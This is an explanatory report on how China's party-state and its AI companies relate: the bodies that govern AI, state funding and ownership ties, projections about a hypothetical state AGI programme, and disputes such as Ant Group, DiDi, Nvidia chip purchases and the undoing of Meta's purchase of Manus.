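# China's state and AI companies, and what a state-backed AGI programme might prioritise

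## Who builds AI in China, and what is being predicted about a state-backed AGI?

The Chinese state supplies money, infrastructure, targets and rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and mostly private firms build the leading models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Analysts commonly predict that the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) would use AGI for infrastructure, more efficient economic management, surveillance and tighter central control. Nobody has shown that China has a state programme to build AGI, so this prediction is about a hypothetical case and rests on evidence of how the Chinese system handles the AI it already has.

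### The bodies that decide

Several bodies share authority over AI, and the Party stands above all of them. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped this bureaucracy in mid-2026, with the warning that parts of the map are informed speculation, because outsiders can see little of the turf wars inside. In simplified form:

- The Party leadership (Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee) sets the political direction, and reaches into the ministries through reporting lines and the Party committees inside them.
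- The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, sets national science strategy and approves laboratories and large research projects.
- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, including the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and AI Plus, the 2025 initiative to spread AI through industry, services and government.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries, leads the rollout of AI Plus and plans computing infrastructure.
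- The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the science commission's office and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and many of the technical standards.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces the binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, and runs the registration and testing of models before public release.
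- Provincial and city governments control local subsidies, premises and some computing resources.

How these bodies work together is much harder to establish than what each does. The NDRC received its coordinating job after ChatGPT alarmed the leadership about the gap with the United States. Beijing never announced the appointment, and Sheehan could not determine how the coordination works or how well.

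The science commission is even more opaque. A reform in March 2023 gave it the strategic planning that the science ministry used to do. The stated aim was to "unify leadership", according to The Diplomat (2023). In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) pieced together who runs the commission and what it does from ministry documents and provincial news. Its chair is Ding Xuexiang, an engineer by training and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. It seems to meet about four times a year, and it has approved a national project for deep-earth exploration and a set of regional innovation centres.

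Provinces and cities matter because they compete to attract AI firms. A local government can offer office space, faster logistics, a limited amount of computing power, and access to city and provincial leaders, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Firms often say the access is the most valuable of these.

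### The builders

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the division of labour between the state and companies with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Three kinds of organisation take part.

The large platforms have the most users and the most money. Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent (the owner of WeChat) all train their own models. ByteDance's Doubao assistant led the consumer market with 168 million monthly users, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Less obvious companies have also joined in, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery firm Meituan. Huawei is comparable in size to the large platforms, but it matters mainly because it makes the Ascend chips that China hopes will replace those of the American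 firm Nvidia, along with the software developers need to use them. It also sells cloud computing.

Start-ups have made most of the headlines. DeepSeek's R1 model caused Nvidia's share price to fall nearly 17% in one day in January 2025. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the lead among Chinese developers changed several times in 2026: DeepSeek released V4 in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and in July Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, unveiled Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model ever. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The platform companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan compete with Moonshot but also hold stakes in it.

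State institutes are the third kind of builder. The best known are the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose purpose is AGI. MERICS counts state-backed laboratories among the front-runners in advanced Chinese AI. That may be true of research and safety testing, but companies released all the models that moved markets in 2025 and 2026.

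Private and state companies are also harder to separate than this sorting implies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, a state institution. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as now partly state-owned, and say its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will back it.

### How close the Chinese models are

By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the public models with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before.

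This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, and then it drops. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then began to grow again. The comparison covers only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A single comparison can make China's position look better or worse. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in October, it scored 55 on a related index, ahead of several American flagships and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Earlier in the year, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American leaders. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap over time, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average since 2023 and never by less than four.

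The gap also differs by skill. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the July model for hacking ability. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they placed it well below the newest frontier models, although its general benchmark scores were near the top. Three months is a fair figure for general ability, but it can't be assumed to hold for every use a state might care about.

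### What would count as a state AGI programme

The definition of AGI given above is the usual one in the United States. People in Chinese laboratories tend to define it more practically, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and according to Graylin and colleagues they treat it as one long-term goal among several. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes AGI as a less common topic among Chinese developers, though DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu are exceptions. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which makes official texts hard to interpret.

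The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the official name for mobilising ministries, laboratories and firms around chosen technologies. In AI, the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and competitions, and sets the standards for evaluating models, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. The system is a general method that can be applied to a dozen technologies at once, and it does not require a deadline for any of them.

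A mission-driven programme is narrower. It has five features:

1. one goal, set by the state;
2. a deadline;
3. a budget of its own;
4. a central authority that can give orders;
5. pooled resources, so that people, money and computing power from many organisations go to the same effort.

The American Apollo programme had all five: the goal was a Moon landing, the deadline was the end of the 1960s, Congress provided money for that purpose, NASA was in charge, and it directed the work of thousands of contractors. The list is useful because people often rely on weaker evidence instead. A city that subsidises AGI research has a budget and perhaps a target date, but no authority over the country's best laboratories. In a speech about winning in AI, Xi may set a goal but provide none of the other four.

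### The projection

If China did build AGI, inside or outside such a programme, the technology would not turn into national power by itself, as the American think tank CNAS points out in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The state would have to apply it to particular tasks, and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. This is why people try to predict which tasks Beijing would choose. The common projection has four parts.

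Infrastructure usually comes first in these predictions. The Chinese state already plans power stations, transmission lines and data centres as one system, a pattern that Yu calls "infrastructural statecraft". The predictions extend this pattern to AGI, which would help to build and run that infrastructure and which the state would treat as a kind of public utility.

The second part is optimisation, which means using AGI to improve how factories, supply chains and public services run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied a version of this idea in Wuhan. Developers there expect AI deployed across the city to learn from the whole range of human activity. They expect AGI to emerge from this learning and then improve the systems it came from.

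Among the predicted priorities of a state-backed AGI, surveillance has the most visible precedent. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) describes drones over Chinese cities and AI-led police operations, and argues that such tools let the Party rely less on human officers. Weber also thinks the tools have limits because people remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship.

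Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, states the last part, central control, most strongly. Johnson expects Beijing to launch national programmes in which large models would work as "cyberneticist operating systems" for industry and government services. If they succeed, Johnson expects frontier AI to become tied to the way the Party governs. The argument relies heavily on documents about today's large models, which Johnson sees as steps towards AGI. The documents support the argument much less if they are read as ordinary industrial policy.

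Some specialists do read them that way. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI at all and want AI as a tool. CNAS takes a middle position, that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, object instead to the picture of an all-powerful state that directs everything from the top and leaves others little room to act.

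"Central control" also covers three different claims, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

Control of the economy would mean planners using AGI to allocate resources or steer firms. This is the operating system Johnson describes, and so far it exists mostly in plans and forecasts.

Control of information means deciding what people can read, write and ask a machine. The evidence that this is a priority comes from laws already in force. China has required companies to file their recommendation algorithms for review since the early 2020s, and has required public chatbots to pass an official review since 2023. Sheehan attributes the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on generative AI to a wish to keep the technology from disrupting existing controls on online content.

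Control of the AI itself would mean that the Party decides who may build, release and run the most capable systems, and that no system escapes its authority. Chinese diplomats say that AI must stay under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that in China this means control by Party bodies such as the CAC, and adds that Beijing resists the idea of an AGI that trains itself beyond anyone's control. If that is right, the wish for control could be a reason not to build AGI as easily as it could shape how AGI is used.

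### Inferring the priorities of a hypothetical programme

China does not have a state-backed AGI programme, so there is no budget to inspect. Analysts have to infer what such a programme might prioritise from what China's leaders say, what the state buys and deploys, and what its institutions reward.

Leaders' words are the most direct evidence, and speeches and plans guide officials across the country. But the public record has important gaps. Goodrich found almost no public reference to the science commission's work on AI, though the commission is almost certainly involved, and the government has not published its science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035. The meaning of published statements can also be disputed. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a sceptic and a believer argue over what the Politburo meant by 通用人工智能, and both can cite the *People's Daily*.

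Purchases and deployed systems are hard-to-fake evidence of what the state wants, but they reflect the technology on sale at the time. In the years around the 2017 plan, Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through specific applications such as speech recognition and computer vision for surveillance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A decade of spending on face recognition therefore shows what the state wanted from that technology, but it is weaker evidence of what the same officials would ask of a system able to do most kinds of mental work.

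Officials' incentives may be the best guide to what they will do, regardless of official plans. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability. That gives them good reason to want AI that attracts companies and helps maintain order, and little reason to spend on a distant scientific goal. These incentives also conflict, since AI that raises output may eliminate jobs, and Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* predicts that the spread of AI will expose competing priorities across the bureaucracy. This reasoning is limited because it is based on a dispersed system in which hundreds of local governments compete for the same firms. A real AGI programme, with one central authority and its own money, could be exempt from most of those pressures.

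## How do the government and the companies coordinate?

Most coordination between the Chinese state and AI companies happens without direct orders. Officials set targets, invest, hand out computing power, buy products, take small shareholdings and license models. No single office controls all of these tools. A company that accepts help usually owes something in return. The obligation may be light, such as opening a branch in a certain city, or it may mean giving a board seat to someone the state chooses.

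### Plans and the national team

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set targets for the size of the whole industry. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists them as core AI output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and over 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. No company is responsible for a particular share of that output. The targets mainly influence officials, who need projects to show progress towards them, so a company whose product fits the plan can more easily ask a ministry or a city for help.

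From 2017 the government assigned "open innovation platforms" to a few large companies, which became AI's "national team". The search company Baidu got autonomous driving, Alibaba got smart cities, Tencent got medical imaging, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm, got voice. Each gained official standing as the leader in its field. In return, the government expected each company to pool resources and bring the technology to market faster.

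These assignments are weak evidence of who leads today, because none of the four fields was general-purpose language models and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot existed yet. Public funding was also modest. In ChinaTalk's staged debate about China and AGI, the sceptic points out that the state's "AI megaproject" of that period spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

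### Investment funds and bank loans

State money for young companies mostly passes through investment funds. In such a fund, limited partners provide the capital and a general partner manages it and chooses the companies, as RIETI's *China in Transition* explains. In a government guidance fund, a central or local government provides some of the capital, brings in private investors and decides which sectors qualify. China began using guidance funds in 2005 to catch up faster in technology, according to Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*.

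A start-up that takes this money gives up some of its shares instead of repaying it like a loan. It may also have to move, because local governments commonly require a fund to invest a certain proportion of the money in their own area, and they use the fund to attract industry. The results are visible in Hunan province, where local companies made up 58% of the investments by Hunan's registered funds in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 41% in 2016. These figures come from *湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), a report on the province's private-equity market by the data firm Zerone.

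Beijing also runs large national funds for particular technologies. Its oldest chip fund, the "Big Fund", dates from 2014 and raised $47 billion in its third round. It pays for semiconductor manufacturing, so AI developers benefit only if it leads to more or better Chinese chips. The newer national AI fund buys shares directly in AI companies, now including DeepSeek.

State banks offer much larger sums on stricter terms. In January 2025 Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, through loans, bonds, equity, insurance and leasing. The launch showed how closely the government and the companies mix. Its co-chairs included the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the main economic ministries and most of the big technology companies attended.

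Only part of the trillion yuan could go towards AGI, because it covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis as well as chips, data and algorithms. Borrowers also have to repay loans, and state banks tend to prefer safe, mature technologies, as the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate argues. One good counterargument for the believer is that the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight official AI hubs as a priority, so a significant share could still pay for infrastructure that large models need.

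### What "over 90% state capital" counts

According to a much-repeated figure, the state supplies over 90% of the capital in China's private-equity market. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, attributes it to Zerone: state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that Zerone tracked in 2025, compared with just under 79% in 2021. (A summary of the article in China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* wrongly moves the 90% to 2022.)

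The measure behind it appears in an annual report that Zerone produces with China Merchants Bank and the news service Cailianshe, *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025). The report's series also has 78.9% for 2021, and reaches 88.8% in 2024. It counts money that institutions have promised to investment funds. The money may arrive years later, and the fund may invest it in anything from biotechnology to buildings. It counts as state money if it was promised by a government body or an institution the state controls, including lenders such as the investment arm of the bank ICBC. AI is a small part of the total. In Hubei province, the largest single commitment of 2025 was 30 billion yuan from a transport company.

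The rising share is also a misleading guide to how much the state was spending. Total commitments fell from about 2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 1.28 trillion in 2024, and began to recover only in 2025. Zerone's percentages, applied to those totals, imply that state commitments fell by more than a quarter while everyone else's fell by about two thirds, so the state's share rose.

Other counts give very different numbers. Ji Xing, a partner at the investment bank Lighthouse Capital, gave a much lower figure in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) looked at fund managers instead of the investors behind them. The figure in the table comes from the magazine's machine-generated summary of that article.

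| What the figure counts | Period | State share |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to funds from all state-controlled institutions (Zerone, in Chen) | 2025 | over 90% |
| Capital run by state-backed fund managers (Yue) | first half of 2026 | 71% |
| Promises to funds from guidance funds and other direct government or local state capital (Zerone) | January to November 2025 | 62.5% |
| Contributions to yuan funds from state-backed and government-affiliated investors (KrASIA) | 2023 | 41% |

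None of these figures is the state's share of Chinese AI companies, because they leave out the large sums that big companies spend from their own earnings. In early 2025, Alibaba alone committed over 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI hardware over three years. The figures do show that a start-up without a rich parent company now has few sources of funding unconnected to the state. This trend may continue. Yue reports that in June 2026, after the State Council tightened the rules for private funds, no new private-equity or venture-capital managers registered, for the first time in the registration system's twelve years.

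### Computing vouchers and state customers

Cities have cheaper ways of helping than buying shares. Shanghai gives out 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power, which a company can use first and pay for later, without a separate application. It also runs a platform that finds spare capacity across different data centres, and another that supplies training data. More than 200 firms have moved into a city incubator for large models. These details come from an article in the state magazine *Outlook Weekly*, republished by Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). The article is flattering and gives no figure for how many voucher users built anything useful.

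The vouchers create a fairly weak obligation. A company has to spend them on computing, and it has a reason to stay in Shanghai, where its jobs and tax payments count towards local officials' results. It can leave if another city makes a better offer.

Government contracts tie the state and companies together more closely, because the state describes the product it wants. Shanghai's state-asset regulator recently published 50 practical problems from eight city-owned companies, including the port operator and Shanghai Electric, and invited AI firms to solve them. The firms get test sites, data and possibly a large customer. In return, they have to build for ports and factories, which may take engineers away from general research. The state also uses purchasing to help chipmakers. Yu describes procurement mandates and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia to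 guarantee a minimum number of buyers for Chinese chips.

### Golden shares and Party committees

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a state-owned entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. In January 2023 a fund linked to the CAC, the internet regulator, took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Neither company needed the money, but the shareholdings gave the state inside knowledge of their decisions and a formal say in some of them.

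Both subsidiaries belong to media businesses, so these stakes are better evidence that the state wants to influence online content than that it wants to direct model training. The state could later use golden shares to direct training, since a director with access to a company's plans would presumably hear about a new model early.

Party committees are more common than golden shares and don't involve ownership. State-owned firms have long had them, and people in the private sector now regard an active committee as mandatory, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. One company told the institute's researchers that it set up a Party cell as soon as it began to grow. Signs in its office identify the Party members, and it holds meetings for employees who might join.

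It is hard to tell how much these committees affect what AI firms build. They give the Party a membership list and a line of communication inside the company, and an executive who belongs to the Party answers to two organisations. But recruitment meetings are not evidence that committee members choose research projects. The company in the Lowy study called Party work good for corporate development, but companies have good reason to praise the arrangement in public whatever they think of it.

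### Registration and meetings with leaders

Developers also deal with the CAC through the review that every public chatbot has to pass, in which the regulator tests the model's answers on political subjects, among other things. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence.

Much of the work now happens locally. Shanghai's internet office had registered 150 generative AI services by 16 March 2026 and 157 by 3 April. A company that releases new services often will deal with the same officials repeatedly, so both sides can sort out problems before a formal refusal. The regulator also learns from the process what the industry is about to release. No investment fund or voucher scheme provides that information across all companies.

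Meetings with national leaders are rarer, and their results are harder to measure. Early in 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and later Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's believer sees the meetings as serious state recognition, while the sceptic notes that hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report. The final report mentioned wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but not AGI.

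Attention from top leaders also doesn't guarantee lasting favour. An earlier premier praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company. The more reliable benefit of a meeting is probably the signal it sends to others, since local officials and state banks take little political risk by helping a founder who has just met Xi.

### DeepSeek from its founding to 2026

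DeepSeek developed largely outside this system of state finance. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for everything, and the company had no external investors, including guidance funds, when R1 made it famous in January 2025. Liang had complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick profits and hesitated to back real innovation. He was not part of the 2017 national team either. Like its competitors, though, DeepSeek still needed official approval to offer a chatbot to the public.

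Rising computing costs and competition for researchers changed this. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, at over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), which valued the company at more than $50 billion. Yang Liang (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, relayed the following breakdown from foreign press reports:

| Investor | Amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
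| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| JD.com (online retail), NetEase (games) and IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 each |
| National AI fund | 1 |

The only investor in this list that is plainly an arm of the state provided 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round. At the reported valuation, that buys roughly 0.3% of the company. Graylin and colleagues are right that DeepSeek is partly state-owned, but this stake is tiny. The private funds may also contain some state money. DeepSeek's managers checked who had invested in those funds to keep out investors they did not want.

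The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is small, but its legal terms mean that Liang cannot simply treat the state as a silent partner. The fund invested in the company directly and has voting rights. Everyone else put money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them financial information but no vote, and they cannot sell for five years. The fund's 0.3% of the shares is too little to outvote Liang, whose control the deal was designed to protect, and the reports do not mention a veto or a board seat.

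Liang did not change his plans to suit the new shareholder, at least in what he told investors. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly assured them in the month before the deal that he was still pursuing AGI. By October DeepSeek was already raising at least another $12 billion, with Tencent's backing. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) notes that reports disagreed about the final size.

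DeepSeek's competitors rely more visibly on the state. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* reports that Moonshot's new shareholders include a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and the state telecoms company China Mobile. Z.ai took money from Alibaba and Tencent and then, in March 2025, from several state-led funds. DeepSeek is a poor guide to the typical start-up because it had a hedge fund to finance it and could wait until it was famous before negotiating with anyone.

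### A stage with many performers

Yu argues that such different companies can exist in one system because the state sets the conditions under which many firms compete, an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism". The state prepares what Yu calls a stage, made up of energy, locations, hardware, skilled people and platforms. To develop skilled people, the government has directed university places and funding towards computer science and engineering, and has made AI education compulsory in primary and secondary schools. It does this years before anyone knows which company will hire the graduates.

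Xi tells financial firms to invest early and in "hard technology", state funds supply the capital, the CAC decides which products reach the public, and the companies have Party committees. The state's role in financing start-ups is also growing. Someone who sees a single state-directed project would see these tools as a chain of command.

The behaviour of the companies and local governments counts against this view. Several laboratories are using scarce chips to build competing models, and cities are outbidding each other for the same start-ups. The director of a single project would not normally want either. ChinaTalk's sceptic observed in early 2025 that China's AI chips were scattered across small clusters, many of them underused. For *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2020) interviewed experts on Chinese AI before the boom in language models, and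 found that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital was already helping to drive the field forward. They also put government at the centre of the system, so competition is compatible with a strong state role.

The companies' history is also evidence against the idea of a single project. *Western finance and the rise of Chinese tech power* points out that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance began as private companies and grew with global capital, including stock-market listings in New York and Hong Kong and investments from American firms such as BlackRock. The state did not plan their creation, though it did much to shape the market in which they grew.

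Yu's account fits the evidence better, with one qualification. The official slogan says that the government builds the stage and enterprises perform on it, but the government is now also buying shares in those enterprises. If state funds end up holding large stakes in most of the leading start-ups, the funds could push these companies to merge or share computing power, and the number of real competitors might fall without anyone announcing a national project.

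### Does the state's help work?

The best-known evidence that this coordination can work comes from face recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese companies that won contracts from public-security agencies. These contracts bring in money and can also give companies access to large amounts of surveillance video for training their software. To isolate the effect of the data, the economists estimated how much video each agency could collect, then compared companies contracted by agencies with more video to those contracted by agencies with less, before and after the contracts began.

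The companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more software for customers outside government. Because both groups had won police contracts, income and prestige alone can't easily explain the difference. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study by the same economists and Kao, found that companies released about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract for face recognition than before. That figure reflects the effect of the whole contract, including the money, rather than the data alone.

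This finding is specific to face recognition in a particular period. Police cameras produce the data that face-recognition systems need, which private companies could not easily collect themselves. Developers of language models rely mainly on text and code, much of it from the public internet, so police video is much less useful to them. Government records might help with some specialised tasks, but the study can't show how much.

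Evidence on state investment is more mixed. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes research that traced investments by 1,863 government funds between 2000 and 2023, through thousands of intermediate funds, to the companies that received the money. About 23% of it went to AI-related firms, a broad category of 1.4 million companies. The underlying paper, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) by Beraja, Peng and colleagues, found that government funds chose companies with weaker early results than private funds did, but that these companies then grew faster. Private investors often followed the government's lead. This suggests that state funds found some promising companies that others had missed, but the companies may also have grown because of the favours that tend to come with state backing.

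Private fund managers are less enthusiastic. Stanford SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers asked fund managers to judge possible investors with different characteristics. On average the managers disliked government investors, and the most successful managers disliked them most. If the best managers avoid state money when they can, it will tend to go to weaker ones. Avoiding it is much harder now than in 2019, because so many other investors have left.

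Waste is also easy to find. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. It interprets this turnover as a normal result of industrial policy, in which the state funds far more companies than can survive and a few strong ones remain. That may be true, but the number of failures can't prove it, since a policy that only wasted money would also produce many failures. A better test would be whether state-funded start-ups reach the frontier more often than others. DeepSeek, the most famous success so far, reached it with hedge-fund money.

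### How American ties compare

The American government also has close ties to its AI and chip companies. It subsidises chip factories under the 2022 CHIPS Act, and in August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel, a far larger stake than the Chinese national AI fund holds in DeepSeek, though without a board seat. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. State shareholdings, subsidies and military customers are therefore not unique to China. The largest difference in finance is where ordinary investment comes from. American start-ups can raise enormous sums without going to a government fund, and Microsoft alone had put about $14 billion into OpenAI by early 2025. The other differences concern control. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without a licence from any regulator, whereas Baidu had to wait for one, and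 American companies have no equivalent of a ruling-party committee inside the company.

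## Who decides when the state and the companies want different things?

The Chinese state can overrule any AI company in China, and in the open conflicts since 2020 it has usually done so when its leaders cared enough. Companies can rarely refuse, but they can influence the rules, and officials have more than once softened or reversed a measure after seeing the damage it did. The relationship is only partly an alliance, though people often call it one, because the state can stop companies from leaving. When the start-up Manus sold itself to the American company Meta, for example, Beijing undid the sale.

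### Ant Group and DiDi

In late 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma built out of Alibaba, planned to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk. Financial regulators wanted Ant to put up far more of its own money. Ma attacked their approach in an October speech. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale.

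Investors valued Ant at more than $300 billion in 2020, but a share buyback in July 2023 implied a value of about $79 billion. Ma gave up control of the company, and regulators fined it 7.1 billion yuan.

The ride-hailing company DiDi wanted American capital, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) worried about the data DiDi held on Chinese passengers and roads. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested that DiDi delay its listing but had not ordered it to. DiDi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and told app stores to remove DiDi's app. The company left the New York exchange a year later, publicly accepted and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan, and could not sign up new users until January 2023.

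The state began to ease the crackdown in 2022, when economic growth was weak. That April the Politburo promised to support internet platforms, and in February 2025 Ma was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi. No company had the power to force this reversal, so the leadership probably wanted the jobs and investment back. The crackdown is good evidence that the state can stop a firm, but much weaker evidence that it wants to run one, because it took over neither company.

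### Nvidia's chips or Chinese ones

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would rather train models on Nvidia's chips, which come with software their engineers already know. The state wants them to buy Chinese chips, partly so that American export controls do less damage. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding.

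According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The attempt delayed the model's launch. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the finished model.

The big platforms got concessions in return. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou had offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, after the platforms complained that these chips used more electricity for the same work. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

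Nearly all of these reports rely on anonymous sources, because Beijing seldom publishes instructions of this kind. That suits officials, who can relax an unwritten rule without admitting a change of policy. It also means outsiders can't be sure how strict the rule was originally.

### Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It has Chinese founders but moved its base to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. The founders wanted a rich buyer and a world market, while the state wanted to keep the technology and the people who make it.

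In April 2026 China's planning agency, the NDRC, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In early June new rules tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

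The order worked even though the buyer was American and the seller had left China. Beijing's leverage presumably came from the founders' ties to China and from Meta's business with Chinese advertisers, though neither company has said why it complied. Meta lost its acquisition and Manus's owners lost a $2 billion sale. Manus itself recovered quickly, and Peng reports that by October it had raised more than $500 million, was reopening its Beijing office and was hiring heavily.

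Manus is the most useful of these cases for judging how Beijing would treat a company with valuable AI, because the state objected to AI technology coming under foreign ownership. The Ant dispute was about loans and the DiDi dispute was about data.

### From the July talks to the October draft

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne reports that officials raised the idea of making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. They feared Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and what Washington might do with it. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, describes the government as trying to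 balance the spread of China's open models against the dangers of stronger ones.

The companies risked losing customers around the world, whom they had won with cheap and capable models. Officials also asked the industry whether to stop manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. That could hurt the chip designers, because Chinese factories would struggle to replace the lost production.

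On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft. The notice from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The draft is milder than the July options on the points that mattered most to the companies:

| Subject | Options in July | Draft of October |
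|---|---|---|
| Foreign use of the best models | Limits on closed and open models | Online access stays free; most open releases get automatic licences |
| Chips made abroad to Chinese designs | A possible ban | Automatic licences for production abroad |
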